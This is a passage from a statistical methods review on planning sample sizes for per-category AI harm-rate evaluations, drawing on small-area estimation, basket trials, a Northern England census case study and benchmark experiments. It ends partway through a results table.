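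Partial pooling can make an overlooked harm look rarer than it is, which is the more dangerous direction of error. In the first section's example of eleven categories at 4 per cent and one at 16, the spread is 3.3 points even with the outlier included. With 40 items per category, the pooled estimate for the bad category would average only about 10 per cent. Pooling also raises the estimates for clean categories. In a reanalysis of a cancer trial, Chen and colleagues estimated a response rate of around 20 per cent for prostate cancer, although no prostate cancer patient in the trial had responded.

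This is consistent with partial pooling being more accurate on average. If the true rates follow the prior, no other estimate has a lower mean squared error, averaged over the rates that the prior allows. Longford (2006), in *Sample Size Calculation for Small-Area Estimation*, makes this averaging explicit. The best weight for an area depends on the squared distance between its rate and the overall mean. That distance is unknown in advance, so Longford replaces it with its average over the areas, σ². For the category at 1 per cent, the squared distance is 16 and the average is 4, so the model treats the category as much closer to the overall mean than it is.

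Interval coverage has the same problem, because Kawano and colleagues also measure it as an average: the weighted share of categories whose interval contains the true rate. For a true rate of 1 per cent and 300 items, the 95 per cent interval from the beta-binomial model contains the true rate only if there are 3 or fewer harmful responses, which happens about 65 per cent of the time. If the other eleven categories had coverage of 97.7 per cent, the average would still be 95. An evaluator can therefore meet the stated coverage across the table while the interval for the most unusual category misses the true rate about a third of the time.

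Some assumption about similarity is hard to avoid. *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials*, a 2024 overview, reports that the methods it reviews all assume that the groups' response rates come from a common population distribution. The evaluator can at least print the direct estimate beside the pooled one and look closely at any category where the two differ by more than sampling error would explain.

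### Estimating the spread from a dozen categories

The savings formula assumes that the evaluator knows μ and σ. In practice both come from the data, and this costs items.

If all twelve categories have the same number of items and σ is 2 points, having to estimate the shared mean raises the requirement only slightly, from 356 items to about 369. The effect is much larger when σ is 1 point. Each category then needs about 137 items instead of none, because the shared mean must still be measured.

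Having to estimate σ increases the number of items needed. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* (Keto and Pahkinen, 2017) uses a standard approximation of the mean squared error, which adds separate terms for estimating the mean and the variances to a main term. It cites earlier work in which the main term generally contributes over 90 per cent of the total. In the harm example with 356 items, the main term contributes 92 per cent. Allowing for the other terms raises the requirement to about 392 items per category, which reduces the saving from 25 per cent to about 17 per cent.

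Even this assumes that the planner has used the right σ. Suppose an evaluator knew the twelve true rates exactly and found a standard deviation of 2 points. If the rates are a random sample from a normal distribution, a 95 per cent interval for σ runs from 1.4 to 3.4 points. As σ rises across that interval, the saving given by the formula falls from 50 to 9 per cent, and the requirement rises from 238 to 434 prompts. More prompts would not narrow this range, because it comes from having only twelve categories.

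Sampling noise makes the problem worse when each category has few items. At 40 items each, direct estimates with a mean of 5 per cent have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points from sampling alone. If σ is really 2 points, the twelve estimates would still vary less than that in roughly three tests out of ten. A simple method that subtracts the sampling variance from the observed variance would then set σ to zero and give every category the same rate. The evaluator might take this as evidence that the categories are alike, although the test was too small to show whether they are.

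A Bayesian model avoids estimating σ as zero by averaging over its plausible values, but the result depends on the prior for σ. Kawano and colleagues use a flat prior on σ². With few categories, this prior leaves considerable weight on large spreads, so the model pools the categories less. Sugasawa and colleagues prove, for their own model with flat priors, that the parameters have finite posterior variances if the number of areas exceeds p + 6, where p is the number of regression coefficients. Twelve categories satisfy this condition with an intercept and up to four covariates. The condition is a minimum for a usable analysis, and meeting it does not mean the data determine σ well.

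Chen and colleagues show how much the prior can matter. They simulated a trial of four tumour types with 30 patients each, and fitted the same hierarchical model with two priors for the variance between groups. One prior allowed moderate borrowing and the other strongly favoured a small variance. The table gives the results for the tumour type with a 15 per cent response rate, at which the treatment counts as ineffective.

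| Situation | Result | Moderate prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types at 15% | Patients borrowed | 10 to 12 | 73 to 75 |
| Other three types at 30% | Patients borrowed | 6.9 | −14.6 |
| Other three types at 30% | False positive rate | 6.8% | 50.5% |

When the treatment worked in all four groups, though, the strong prior detected the effect about 96 per cent of the time, against roughly 72 per cent for the moderate prior and 58 per cent for a separate analysis of each group. The two priors therefore suit different beliefs about the groups, and four groups provide too little data to show which belief is right.

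A measure based only on variance would not have shown the damage. Chen and colleagues also calculated the borrowing from the reduction in variance. For the ineffective group under the strong prior, this gave a gain of 17.2 patients, while the error-based measure gave a loss of 14.6. The posterior CV has the same weakness because it contains no term for bias.

They also adjusted the amount of borrowing directly, tuning two other designs so that each group would borrow about 30 patients when the treatment worked in every group and none when it failed only in that group. The designs kept about 90 per cent power and halved the worst false positive rate. An evaluator could similarly set a prior for σ by stating how many items a typical category may borrow. Chen and colleagues cite a convention that the borrowed information should not exceed the group's own sample. The twelve-category example meets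 this convention, with 356 items per category and 118 borrowed, but would fall far short of it with 40 items per category.

### Dividing a fixed budget among categories

Often the evaluator has a fixed number of items to distribute. Longford assigns each area a priority, then chooses the sample sizes that minimize the sum of the mean squared errors, weighted by priority. For direct estimates with the same variance within each area, the sample sizes are proportional to the square root of the priority. A category with four times the priority of the others therefore gets twice as many items as each of them.

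Pooling changes the division, because every category also receives the same number of borrowed items. If m is that number (the variance inside a category divided by σ², or 119 in the example), the optimal sizes come from three steps:

1. Add m items per category to the budget.
2. Divide the enlarged total in proportion to the square roots of the priorities.
3. Subtract m from each category.

The table applies this to twelve categories, one of which has four times the priority of each of the others.

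| Total items | Estimates | Priority category | Each other category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,275 | Direct | 658 | 329 |
| 4,275 | Pooled | 758 | 320 |
| 480 | Direct | 74 | 37 |
| 480 | Pooled | 174 | 28 |

With the larger budget, pooling makes little difference. With 480 items, the priority category gets more than twice as many as it would without pooling. If its priority were more than about 25 times that of the others, the formula would give the others a negative number of items, which in practice means none. Molefe, Shangodoyin and Clark, who develop a similar allocation, call this an unappealing property. It would be hard to defend in a harm report, because without items from a category, there are no data to show that the model is wrong about it.

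Longford's example is a survey of 10,000 people in the 26 Swiss cantons. With one set of priorities, pooling changed the sample size for the largest canton from 1,199.5 to 1,219.5 and for the smallest from 81.6 to 73.4. Longford concludes that the allocation for direct estimates is close to optimal unless the areas are very alike, with σ² less than about 0.05 of the variance within an area. Harm rates can easily fall below that limit. The ratio is 0.008 in the twelve-category example, because a single yes-or-no outcome is very noisy compared with the differences between categories. Longford's conclusion therefore applies poorly to small harm tests, though the allocations with and without pooling are again similar once each category has several hundred items.

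An evaluator who also publishes an overall harm rate faces a further trade-off between the precision of that rate and the precision of the rates for small categories. In the Swiss example, equal samples in every canton raised the standard error of the national estimate from 0.100 to 0.143, equivalent to halving the sample. Proportional samples avoid this but leave the small cantons with little data. An evaluator who weights the overall rate by user traffic would likewise make it less precise by giving a rare category as many items as a common one.

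A CV ceiling is also hard to include in this kind of optimization, because a category either passes or fails. Longford suggests a penalty for each unreported area, but warns that a high penalty leads to a design in which as many areas as possible barely pass. An alternative is to assign each unreported area the error a reader would make by using the overall mean in its place. This seems more sensible for harm rates, since a reader who finds a blank cell will probably assume a rate near the average.

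Keto and Pahkinen tested a pooled allocation on real data. Their population was 9,815 Finnish apartments for sale in 14 districts, and the aim was to estimate the total price in each district from only 112 apartments. They drew 1,500 samples for each of several allocations and estimated the totals with a model that used apartment size as a covariate. Their own allocation, which takes the model into account, had the lowest average relative error:

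| Allocation | Mean relative error over districts | Apartments from Helsinki | Relative error for Helsinki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keto and Pahkinen's | 15.65% | 7 | 22.7% |
| Equal | 16.48% | 8 | 21.9% |
| Proportional | 16.52% | 7 | 23.2% |
| Longford-type, area estimates only | 19.51% | 21 | 12.7% |

The gain over equal allocation is less than one percentage point, and there was no gain for Helsinki, the district that differed most from the rest. Apartments there cost more than three times the overall average. The error for Helsinki was much lower under the allocation that sampled more of its apartments, even though that allocation had the highest average error of those tested.

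Keto and Pahkinen's allocation gave two small districts no sample apartments, yet their relative errors were only 8.1 and 6.6 per cent, among the lowest in the study. Keto and Pahkinen take this as evidence that the model can produce reliable estimates for districts without data, but they note that both districts had average prices and apartment sizes close to those of the whole population. An unsampled district like Helsinki would have had a much larger error, and the sample could not have revealed it.

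*Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (2024) warns that large groups in medical trials can outweigh the information from small ones during borrowing. But *Incorporating historic information to further improve power when conducting Bayesian information borrowing*, a study of borrowing from earlier trials, finds that smaller groups benefit more from the extra information. The Fay–Herriot model weights each category's contribution to the mean in proportion to 1/(σ² + d), which limits the influence of large categories. In the harm example, a category with 2,000 items has less than four times the influence of one with 40, compared with fifty times if all the items were simply merged.

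### Sample sizes in basket trials

Basket trials are a close parallel to harm categories because they must reach a conclusion about every group of patients, though each group may have only a few dozen. In *Bayesian sample size determination in basket trials borrowing information between subsets*, Zheng, Grayling and colleagues (2022) derive sample sizes for trials that compare a treatment with a control. Each group must be large enough to show either that the treatment works or that its effect falls short of a useful size. As in the formula for harm rates, the number of patients is proportional to the precision required minus the precision borrowed from the other groups. Because each group's requirement depends on the sizes of the others, they solve for all the groups together.

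The planner states in advance how different each pair of groups is, on a scale from 0 for fully comparable to 1. In an example with seven cancer types and identical outcome distributions, the required total falls from 324.8 patients to 62.3, or from 46.4 to 8.9 per group. When the effects diverge as much as in a published trial, the total falls only about 5 per cent, from 178.2 to 168.4. In a smaller example based on a real trial with three groups of 40, 25 and 25 patients, an illustrative set of differences reduces the group sizes to about 33, 12 and 18.

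In simulations, the smaller samples kept the false-positive rate in each group near or below the planned 5 per cent, and the method tolerated moderate errors in the stated differences. But fewer trials reached a clear conclusion if the final analysis borrowed less information than the plan assumed. An evaluator who plans for 356 items per category and then finds that the rates vary by 5 points has the same problem, because a category at the average rate would now need about 100 more items.

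Zheng and colleagues caution that the stated differences should reflect what the planner believes about the groups, not a wish for a small sample, and they consider a pilot study the best basis. For a harm test, an earlier model's rates in the same categories could serve as the pilot. But if the developer has since trained the system against some of the harms, the spread of the rates may have changed as well as their average.

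## A planning procedure from official statistics, tested on census data

The savings formula in the previous section covers a simple model with one shared mean and one spread. An evaluator who adds covariates, or splits each harm category by type of attack, has no such formula and needs to simulate the test. Dutey-Magni developed a procedure for doing this in official statistics. It searches for the smallest sample with which a pooled model would almost never produce a rate whose CV exceeds the 20 per cent ceiling. Dutey-Magni tested it on 2011 census data for Northern England, which supply true rates for comparison.

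The manuscript is a draft from January 2018, and no journal version appears to exist. An earlier version is a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Statistical Models for Small Area Public Health Intelligence on Chronic Morbidity* (Dutey-Magni, 2017).

### Forerunners in medicine and auditing

Joseph, Wolfson and du Berger (1995) set out interval criteria for a single proportion, which M'Lan and colleagues later extended. Their algorithm searched for the smallest adequate sample by repeatedly halving the range between zero and the size given by the usual non-Bayesian formula. Medical researchers still plan trials with these criteria. *A randomised controlled trial comparing epinephrine and dexamethasone to placebo*, a plan for a trial in infants with bronchiolitis, used the average-length criterion. The team took a prior from experts, simulated 1,500 trials and chose 410 infants per arm, which kept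 the average width of the 95 per cent interval for the difference in admission rates below 9 percentage points.

A harm report estimates many proportions, and the closest early method was for auditing hospitals. Zou and Normand (2001), in *On determination of sample size in hierarchical binomial models*, considered k hospitals with n patients each, using a study of discharge planning for heart failure patients as their example. They modeled each hospital's rate as a draw from a shared beta distribution. The fuller version also puts priors on that distribution's parameters, so the planner does not have to fix the spread between hospitals in advance. They simulated data from the model and chose n based on the lengths of the resulting intervals. Normand and Zou (2002), in *Sample size considerations in observational health care quality studies*, then examined how the number of hospitals and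 the number of patients in each affect comparisons between hospitals.

According to Dutey-Magni, the hospital method limits the average interval width across hospitals, so a few hospitals could still have very wide intervals. It also involves testing candidate sample sizes one after another, which takes a lot of computing when the model is slow to fit.

Financial auditors face a problem with rare events. In their working paper *On a Bayesian sample size determination problem with applications to auditing*, which preceded their 2006 article, Sahu and Smith chose the number of account items to test so that the risk of a wrong decision stays below a set limit. One reason for a Bayesian approach is that senior auditors often have strong opinions about the accounts before testing. They also used separate priors for planning and analysis.

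### The loss and the search

Dutey-Magni combined these ideas with the suppression rule of a statistical office. If N_d people live in area d, N people live in all areas together, and f is the fraction of people sampled, the loss is:

ℓ(f) = (1/N) Σ N_d × I(CV_d > 0.2)

The indicator I equals 1 if the posterior CV of the area's rate exceeds 20 per cent and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore the share of the population living in areas whose rate the office would have to suppress. A planner might tolerate a loss of 1 per cent.

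As in the plan for a single category, the planner estimates the loss by simulation:

1. Fit the model to pilot data. The posterior distribution of the rates becomes the design prior.
2. Choose a lower and an upper limit for the sampling fraction, and start at the midpoint.
3. Draw a set of true rates from the design prior. Simulate a sample size for each area at the chosen fraction, and then the number of cases in each sample.
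4. Fit the model to the simulated data with the fitting prior, compute every posterior CV and record the loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The share of runs in which the loss exceeds the tolerance is the risk of failure.
6. If the risk is acceptable, the midpoint becomes the new upper limit. Otherwise it becomes the new lower limit. Continue until the interval is narrow enough, and use its upper limit.

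Two formulas in the manuscript disagree with its prose and appear to be misprints. The printed test in step 6 lowers the upper limit when the chance of *meeting* the tolerance is small, which would shrink the sample after a failure. The second formula sets the number of steps at the smallest integer above (b − a)/2h, where a and b are the starting limits and h is the required width. Repeated halving needs about log₂((b − a)/h) steps. Narrowing an interval of 1–4 per cent to a width of 0.1 percentage points takes 5 steps by halving, but the printed formula gives 16. The version above follows the prose, as does the search in the case study.

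The procedure also assumes that the loss never rises as the sample grows. Dutey-Magni considers this reasonable but does not prove it for these models.

### Long-term illness in Northern England

The case study was about how large a survey would have to be to replace a census table on limiting long-term illness. The table has 11,736 cells, one for each of six age groups in 1,956 small areas of about 7,500 people each.

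The precision standard, which came from ONS, requires a CV of at most 20 per cent for any count that represents at least 3 per cent of an area's population. In an area of 8,000 people, the smallest such count is 240 people with an illness, give or take at most 94. About 49 per cent of the cells were large enough for the standard to apply. Dutey-Magni applied it only to the number of people with an illness, because few health statisticians would publish the number of people without an illness. The strict settings allowed no suppressed cells and a risk of failure of at most 1 per cent.

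The model predicted the log-odds of illness in each cell from the age group and several covariates, including emergency hospital admissions, child poverty, mortality and house prices. A spatial term pulled each area's estimate towards those of its neighbours, and another term allowed each cell to differ from the prediction. In the prior used to fit the model, Dutey-Magni expected these two terms to have a combined variance of about 0.1. At a harm rate of 5 per cent, that would be a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

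The prior does not quite match this aim. Dutey-Magni gave each term a mean precision of 5, but a precision of 5 corresponds to a variance of 0.2, or 0.4 for both terms. With almost 2,000 areas, the data probably outweigh this slip. Data from an evaluation with twelve categories would do much less to offset a similar one.

The pilot was a simulated 1 per cent sample of 146,574 people. The search then took four steps from a starting interval of 1 to 4 per cent:

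| Fraction tried | Risk, eligibility from the model | Risk, eligibility from the census | Interval after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% to 4% |
| 3.25% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% to 3.25% |
| 2.875% | 0% | 1.0% | 2.5% to 2.875% |
| 2.6875% | 0% | 0.5% | 2.5% to 2.6875% |

The result was a sampling fraction of 2.6875 per cent, or an effective sample of 394,103 people, about 34 per cell. A cell of average size that only just qualifies for the standard has an illness rate of about 18 per cent, and a direct estimate for it would need 114 people, or 9 per cent of the cell. The model therefore reduced the required sample by roughly 70 per cent.

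The last digits of the sampling fraction mean little. A real planner has no census and must use the model, as the search did, to decide which cells are eligible. With the census counts, the risk at 2.875 per cent would have been just over the limit, and the search would have moved up to a fraction between 2.875 and 3.25 per cent. The difference came from two failed runs out of about 200. Even 200 runs without a failure would only show, by the upper bound for clean categories, that the risk is below 1.5 per cent.

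An *effective* sample is measured in independent random draws, but household surveys interview several members of the same household, who tend to resemble each other. Survey planners correct for this with a *design effect*, the factor by which the sample has to grow to give the same information. Dutey-Magni estimated a design effect of 1.16 for the illness question in the English Housing Survey and 1.44 in the Health Survey for England, which would raise the required sample to about 457,000 or 568,000 people.

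### Checking the plan against the census

The search draws the true rates from the model, so it assumes that the model is right. Dutey-Magni therefore ran a second simulation, drawing 400 samples directly from the census table at each of two sampling fractions, to compare four kinds of estimate. The errors below are root mean squared errors in percentage points, averaged over all cells. The last column shows the published suppression rates, converted to shares of the eligible cells.

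| Estimates | Error, 2% sample | Error, 4% sample | Change | Eligible cells above the ceiling, 2% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7.7 | 5.5 | −29% | about 77% |
| Pooled, no covariates | 4.0 | 3.5 | −12% | about 38% |
| Pooled, with covariates | 2.2 | 2.1 | −3% | almost none |
| Covariates and spatial term | 2.1 | 2.0 | −4% | almost none |

Pooling alone halved the error, and adding covariates nearly halved it again. Only the models with covariates could have filled the table from a 2 per cent sample. The spatial term added very little, although illness rates cluster geographically. In the thesis, Dutey-Magni concludes that a simple map of neighbours did not materially improve precision.

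The table also shows that a larger sample hardly helps the better models. Dutey-Magni attributes nearly all of their remaining error to bias, meaning a cell's average error over repeated samples from the same census. For instance, an area with more illness than its covariates predict gets an estimate that is too low in almost every sample. The measure behind this claim averages the size of the error in each sample, so it includes random noise as well as bias, but the conclusion still seems right. If doubling the sample halves the noise part of the squared error and leaves the bias unchanged, the figures for the model with covariates imply that bias makes up about nine tenths of the squared error at a 2 per cent sample.

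The model also overestimated the uncertainty of its estimates. At the 2 per cent sample, posterior CVs were on average 32 per cent too high without covariates and 51 per cent too high with them. Dutey-Magni reads this as a sign that the model is misspecified. The overestimate makes the plan conservative, because some cells fail the ceiling although their actual error is small enough. In the census simulation with covariates, fewer than 1 per cent of the 2 per cent samples produced a failing cell, so the search had set the sample size about a third higher than necessary.

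However, this margin of safety holds only on average. Errors were larger in some parts of the map, and errors in neighbouring areas tended to go in the same direction. Dutey-Magni describes hotspots with errors of 1 to 2 percentage points, but the maps' colour scales run to about 20 points, so a few cells were probably much worse. The posterior CV would not have revealed them because it ignores bias.

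In a more worrying example, the thesis used a real housing survey to estimate illness and poor health in small areas. The pooled estimates were too low, particularly where health was worst. Underestimation is the dangerous error in a harm report too. Dutey-Magni adds that comparing the pooled estimates with the survey's own direct estimates would have revealed the problem even without a census.

### Children as a stand-in for rare harms

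Most eligible cells had illness rates far above typical harm rates. Children under 15 are the best comparison, with an average illness rate of about 4 per cent and a standard deviation of 1.1 points between areas. The 3 per cent rule excluded all of their cells, so the search did not require precise estimates for them.

In the census simulation, a 2 per cent sample contains about 25 children per area. At that size, a pooled model should give an area's own data only about 8 per cent of the weight, and the theory in the previous section predicts an error of about 1.05 points. The simulation found an error of 1.0 points without covariates, which confirms the formula on real rates. However, the estimates contain little information about each area, because most of their apparent accuracy comes from the areas being alike.

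The average error for children, relative to the true rates, fell from 106 per cent with direct estimates to 30 per cent with pooling and 21 per cent with covariates. Doubling the sample left the last figure at 21 per cent, so even the best model missed a 20 per cent standard on average, and more data of the same kind would not have fixed this. An evaluator with harm rates of around 4 per cent should expect results closer to these than to the case study's successful main result.

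### A ceiling that the model can meet without data

*Responsible AI and Algorithmic Adoption in Methodology Development for National Statistical Offices* (2026) describes a search for the smallest sampling fraction that meets several precision targets at once, for a country and for each of its regions or other domains. The targets included a coefficient of variation of 3 per cent nationally and 8 per cent by domain. In simulations on synthetic populations, the method cut the sample by 80 per cent. The national intervals contained the true value in every run for employment and in 96 per cent of runs for unemployment, but the results by domain were less consistent.

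*More with Less* (2026) explains where such large reductions come from. When 15 per cent of the original sample remains, the variance between groups is about 0.054 times the sampling variance of a group's own data, so those data receive about 5 per cent of the weight. For a small group with a rate of 1.7 per cent, the posterior CV is then about 15.6 per cent and hardly depends on the sample size.

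As in the earlier example with a spread of 1 point, such a group would meet a 20 per cent ceiling without any data of its own. The 80 per cent reduction may be justified for employment, where statisticians have decades of data on how much groups differ, but for a new AI model it would depend almost entirely on an assumption about σ.

The *Responsible AI* method partly guards against this with separate limits on actual error and with checks on interval coverage. Dutey-Magni's loss includes neither, so a planner who adopts it should add them to step 4. The simulation already contains the true rates, so comparing each estimate with its true rate requires no extra simulation. The planner can also test robustness by drawing the true rates from a wider distribution than the model assumes.

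### From areas to prompt categories

Most parts of the procedure have a counterpart in a harm evaluation:

| Census case study | Harm evaluation |
|---|---|
| Area and age group | Harm category, possibly split by type of attack |
| Population of each cell | Number of prompts per category in a traffic log or a fixed prompt set |
| 1 per cent pilot | Small random sample scored in advance, or an earlier model's results |
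| Hospital admissions, poverty, mortality | Automated judge's scores, earlier models' harm rates |
| Neighbouring areas | No natural counterpart |
| 3 per cent eligibility rule | Lowest harm rate to publish as an estimate |
| Design effect | Allowance for near-duplicate prompts |
| Census table | Complete scoring of a fixed prompt set |

A traffic log or a fixed prompt set supplies the **population counts** once someone has sorted the prompts into categories. If the target is every prompt that somebody could write about fraud, there is no count and therefore no weight to use in the loss. If the weights come from traffic, a category with 0.5 per cent of the traffic could stay blank in every report while the loss remained below a tolerance of 1 per cent. Since the rarest requests may concern the most serious harms, an evaluator should weight the categories by severity or, like Dutey-Magni in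 the case study, allow no blanks.

In the census procedure, the number of people sampled from each area is random. An evaluator who has sorted the prompts by category in advance can fix the number sampled from each one. Falorsi and colleagues (2023) report in *Defining the sample designs for small area estimation* that fixing the area sample sizes significantly improves the estimates.

If the pilot data come from an earlier model, new training may have made them out of date. Dutey-Magni suggests discounting old data slightly in such cases. For example, halving the counts in the earlier design prior from 6 and 112 to 3 and 56 keeps the mean the same and raises the standard deviation from 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points.

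**Covariates** mattered more in the case study than any other choice of model structure. The model needs their values for the whole population. If the covariate is an automated judge's score, that means running the system on every prompt and scoring every response, which is worthwhile if human review is the main expense. A covariate can also work well for some groups and badly for others. In the thesis, a model used area characteristics and hospital admissions, but its estimates of the odds of illness were still off by at least 20 per cent in 16 per cent of districts for White residents and 40 per cent for Asian residents. Likewise, a judge that recognizes instructions for violence may miss subtle financial fraud.

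The spatial term depends on which districts share a border. Harm categories have no borders, so an evaluator who kept the term would have to decide whether fraud is closer to hate speech or to self-harm. They could base this on a taxonomy or on earlier results, but would have to defend the choice. The term contributed little in Northern England, so leaving it out seems sensible.

The twelve-category example shows what the strict settings would cost. Suppose the evaluator uses the prior of 6 and 112 for both planning and analysis, allows no blank categories and accepts a 1 per cent risk of failure. A search between 500 and 3,500 items per category then proceeds as follows:

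| Items per category | Risk that at least one category fails | Interval after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.8% | 2,000 to 3,500 |
| 2,750 | 0.4% | 2,000 to 2,750 |
| 2,375 | 0.8% | 2,000 to 2,375 |

The evaluator would run 2,375 items per category, or 28,500 in total. Each category had a 90 per cent chance of passing with the earlier figure of 730 items, and nearly all of the increase is needed for the occasional category with a very low rate.

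An eligibility rule avoids most of this extra testing. For example, the evaluator could publish an estimate only if the posterior mean is at least 3 per cent, and an upper bound otherwise. The posterior CV in this simple model depends only on the posterior mean and the total count, so no simulation is needed. With 690 items per category, or 8,280 in total, every eligible category is guaranteed a CV of at most 20 per cent, and about one category in eight would get an upper bound. A simulation search becomes useful when covariates or several levels of grouping make the posterior CV harder to predict.

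Two other features of the case study are harder to reproduce. The first is a model well established over years of data collection and testing. Dutey-Magni warns that the procedure is unlikely to be reliable without one. Government health surveys can meet that condition, but an evaluator who changes the prompts, the judge and the system every few months cannot. The second is the number of groups, because the spread can be estimated far better from 1,956 areas than from twelve categories.

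An evaluator also usually has no census to check the model against. For a fixed prompt set, the evaluator can score every response from an earlier system and draw repeated samples from those scores, as Dutey-Magni did with the census table. For live traffic, no complete table exists. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) studies an alternative that splits the available data into independent parts, so that one part can test a model fitted to the other. With prompts, the evaluator can simply split each category at random. This check is weak for small categories, because if a category has 40 prompts and a 5 per cent harm rate, each half is expected to contain only one harmful response. Statistical offices have the same difficulty. *Two local diagnostics to evaluate the efficiency of the empirical best predictor* uses Canadian labour survey data in which 68 of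 140 cities have fewer than 100 respondents, and for most of those 68 the direct unemployment rate is too imprecise to publish.

The procedure does not account for how the prompts were selected. Step 3 simulates a random draw from each category, and the census check also draws people at random. If the prompts were handwritten or hand-picked, neither simulation matches how they were chosen, and the resulting CV does not include selection bias.

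## Experiments on AI evaluation records

Dutey-Magni could check a sampling plan against a census because the census held every answer. Some AI evaluation records are similarly complete, because someone has already run every question and scored every response. To compare estimation methods, researchers hide most of the outcomes in such a record, estimate each category's rate from the rest, and measure how far the estimates fall from the true rates.

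Nearly all of these experiments concern accuracy or user satisfaction, with rates far from zero. None used a complete record of harmful responses. Two tests involved rates of about 1 per cent, but both used simulated data.

### From hospital models to language models

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, estimated how well a medical prediction model works in small demographic groups. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 from a record of 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. The prediction model gives every patient a risk score. They modelled the distribution of these scores, with effects of age, race and sex that all groups shared, and calculated each group's error rates from the fitted distribution. The gains over counting errors group by group were largest in small samples and small groups.

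Their second experiment more closely resembles measuring a rare harm. They simulated five million people and set the risk threshold so that the false positive rate was 1 per cent. In all six versions of the simulation, at least one of their models estimated the groups' false positive rates more accurately than counting did. Scores carry more information than yes-or-no outcomes because, even when nobody in a group crosses the threshold, they show how close people came. An evaluator whose automated judge gives each response a harm score could use the same idea. But the estimate would depend on the assumed shape of the score distribution near the threshold, and the simulated scores followed fairly simple formulas.

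The simulation also showed that pooling can fail when the model omits combinations of characteristics that affect the scores, such as race and age together. Such a model estimated one of the performance measures much less accurately than counting did. The problem showed up in cross-validation, where the model predicted held-out scores worse than a simple curve fitted to each group alone.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reused the hospital data in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. They treated performance on 73,988 admissions as the true values and drew samples of 5,000, which they divided into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients. Their method fits a regression to the direct estimates, with a term for each characteristic and another for each group, and a penalty that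 keeps the terms small. Without the penalty, it would return the direct estimates. Across six performance measures, it was considerably more accurate than both direct estimation and Miller and colleagues' method, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The intervals from Miller and colleagues' method were also too narrow and missed the true value too often.

Two classical methods that use no covariates did almost as well as the regression, so pooling alone can be enough when groups are small and similar. Herlihy and colleagues also tested for differences between the groups. They found no significant differences in the share of readmitted patients the model had missed, but attributed this to the small samples rather than equal performance.

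Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) applied pooling to language models in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They tested four small models on twelve multiple-choice datasets, split the questions by topic or task, and drew 1,000 samples from each dataset. Their estimate is a weighted average of the direct estimate and a prediction from a flexible regression, with weights of the same form as in the Fay–Herriot model. Its mean squared error was on average about 30 per cent lower than that of the direct estimate. One dataset, Toxigen, deals with hate speech, but the experiment measured how accurately the models answered its questions, not how often they produced hateful text.

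On tasks that require written answers, the mean squared error fell by 55 per cent for the reading-comprehension set SQuAD2.0 and by 21 per cent for the trivia set TriviaQA, but rose by 60 per cent for the generation tasks of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. The regression's error on the BIG-bench tasks was almost twenty times that of the direct estimates. The direct estimates were already precise, so even a small weight on the regression made them worse.

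Fogliato and colleagues then gave every group the same number of questions. The median reduction in mean squared error was 19 per cent with 10 questions per group and 14 per cent with 50. They also removed the regression's inputs one set at a time. The identity of the language model and its confidence in its answers mattered most, while information about the tasks added little. The regression mainly captured each model's overall performance, so the method pulled the estimates for a model's topics towards that model's average.

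### Correcting an estimate with a covariate

The study by Kawano and colleagues, from September 2026, uses a covariate in two ways. First, it corrects each category's direct estimate with *prediction-powered inference*, a method for combining a few reliable labels (outcomes scored by the standard the evaluator trusts) with many cheap predictions. For a harm rate, the predictions could come from an automated judge and the labels from a human reviewer. The estimate has two parts:

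corrected estimate = judge's average over all responses + average of (label − judge's score) over the labelled sample

Suppose a judge marks 40 of 500 responses, or 8 per cent, as harmful. A reviewer checks a random 50 and finds 2 harmful; the judge had marked 3 of the same 50. The judge's rate in the sample is 2 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 8 − 2 = 6 per cent. The direct estimate, 2 of 50, is 4 per cent. It is lower because the sample contained a smaller share of responses marked by the judge (6 per cent) than the full set (8 per cent).

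If the sample is random, the correction removes the judge's systematic errors on average, so a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

The loss of precision can be large when harm is rare. Take a category with a harm rate of 5 per cent and a judge that catches 80 per cent of harmful responses but also flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. About half of its flags are false alarms. The judge adds more noise than it removes, so to reach a CV of 20 per cent the evaluator needs about 561 labels with the judge and 475 without it, even if the judge has scored a very large number of responses.

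The evaluator can fix this by multiplying the judge's scores by a slope estimated from the labelled sample. If the scores don't correlate with the labels, the slope is near zero and the direct estimate stays nearly unchanged. In this example the best slope is about 0.45, which reduces the number of labels needed to 316. The share of labels saved is r², where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels within the category. Kawano and colleagues estimate one slope for all categories together, which is more stable than a separate slope for each.

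Kawano and colleagues cite two papers on prediction-powered inference across many tasks. One, by Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), applies the tuned correction to results split by task. The other, by Wu, Nair and Candès, combines predictions from other models' results with an adaptive choice of questions. The correction alone still relies on each category's own labels, so it remains imprecise for categories with few labels.

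The second use of the covariate addresses this. Kawano and colleagues feed the corrected estimates into the Fay–Herriot model and use the covariate's average in each category to predict the category's rate. They call the combination *prediction-powered smoothing*. An extended version adds a taxonomy:

true rate = prediction from the covariate + effect of the broad group + effect of the category

With this version, the estimate for credit card fraud would draw more on data from other kinds of fraud than on data from self-harm. The model estimates from the data how much the broad groups differ, and if they do not differ, their effects shrink towards zero.

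### One model on 34 task types

The first test used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of language models' answers to benchmark questions, to estimate the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 task types from five benchmarks. Kawano and colleagues revealed the outcomes for a tenth of the 9,324 questions, about 27 per task type, and repeated this 100 times.

They tried three covariates. The first was the answers of an earlier model specialized in mathematics, and the second was the answers of a small, general-purpose earlier model. The third was each question's historical difficulty, the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had answered it correctly. The table gives the root mean squared error over the task types, where 0.01 is one percentage point of accuracy.

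| Method | Mathematics model | General model | Historical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
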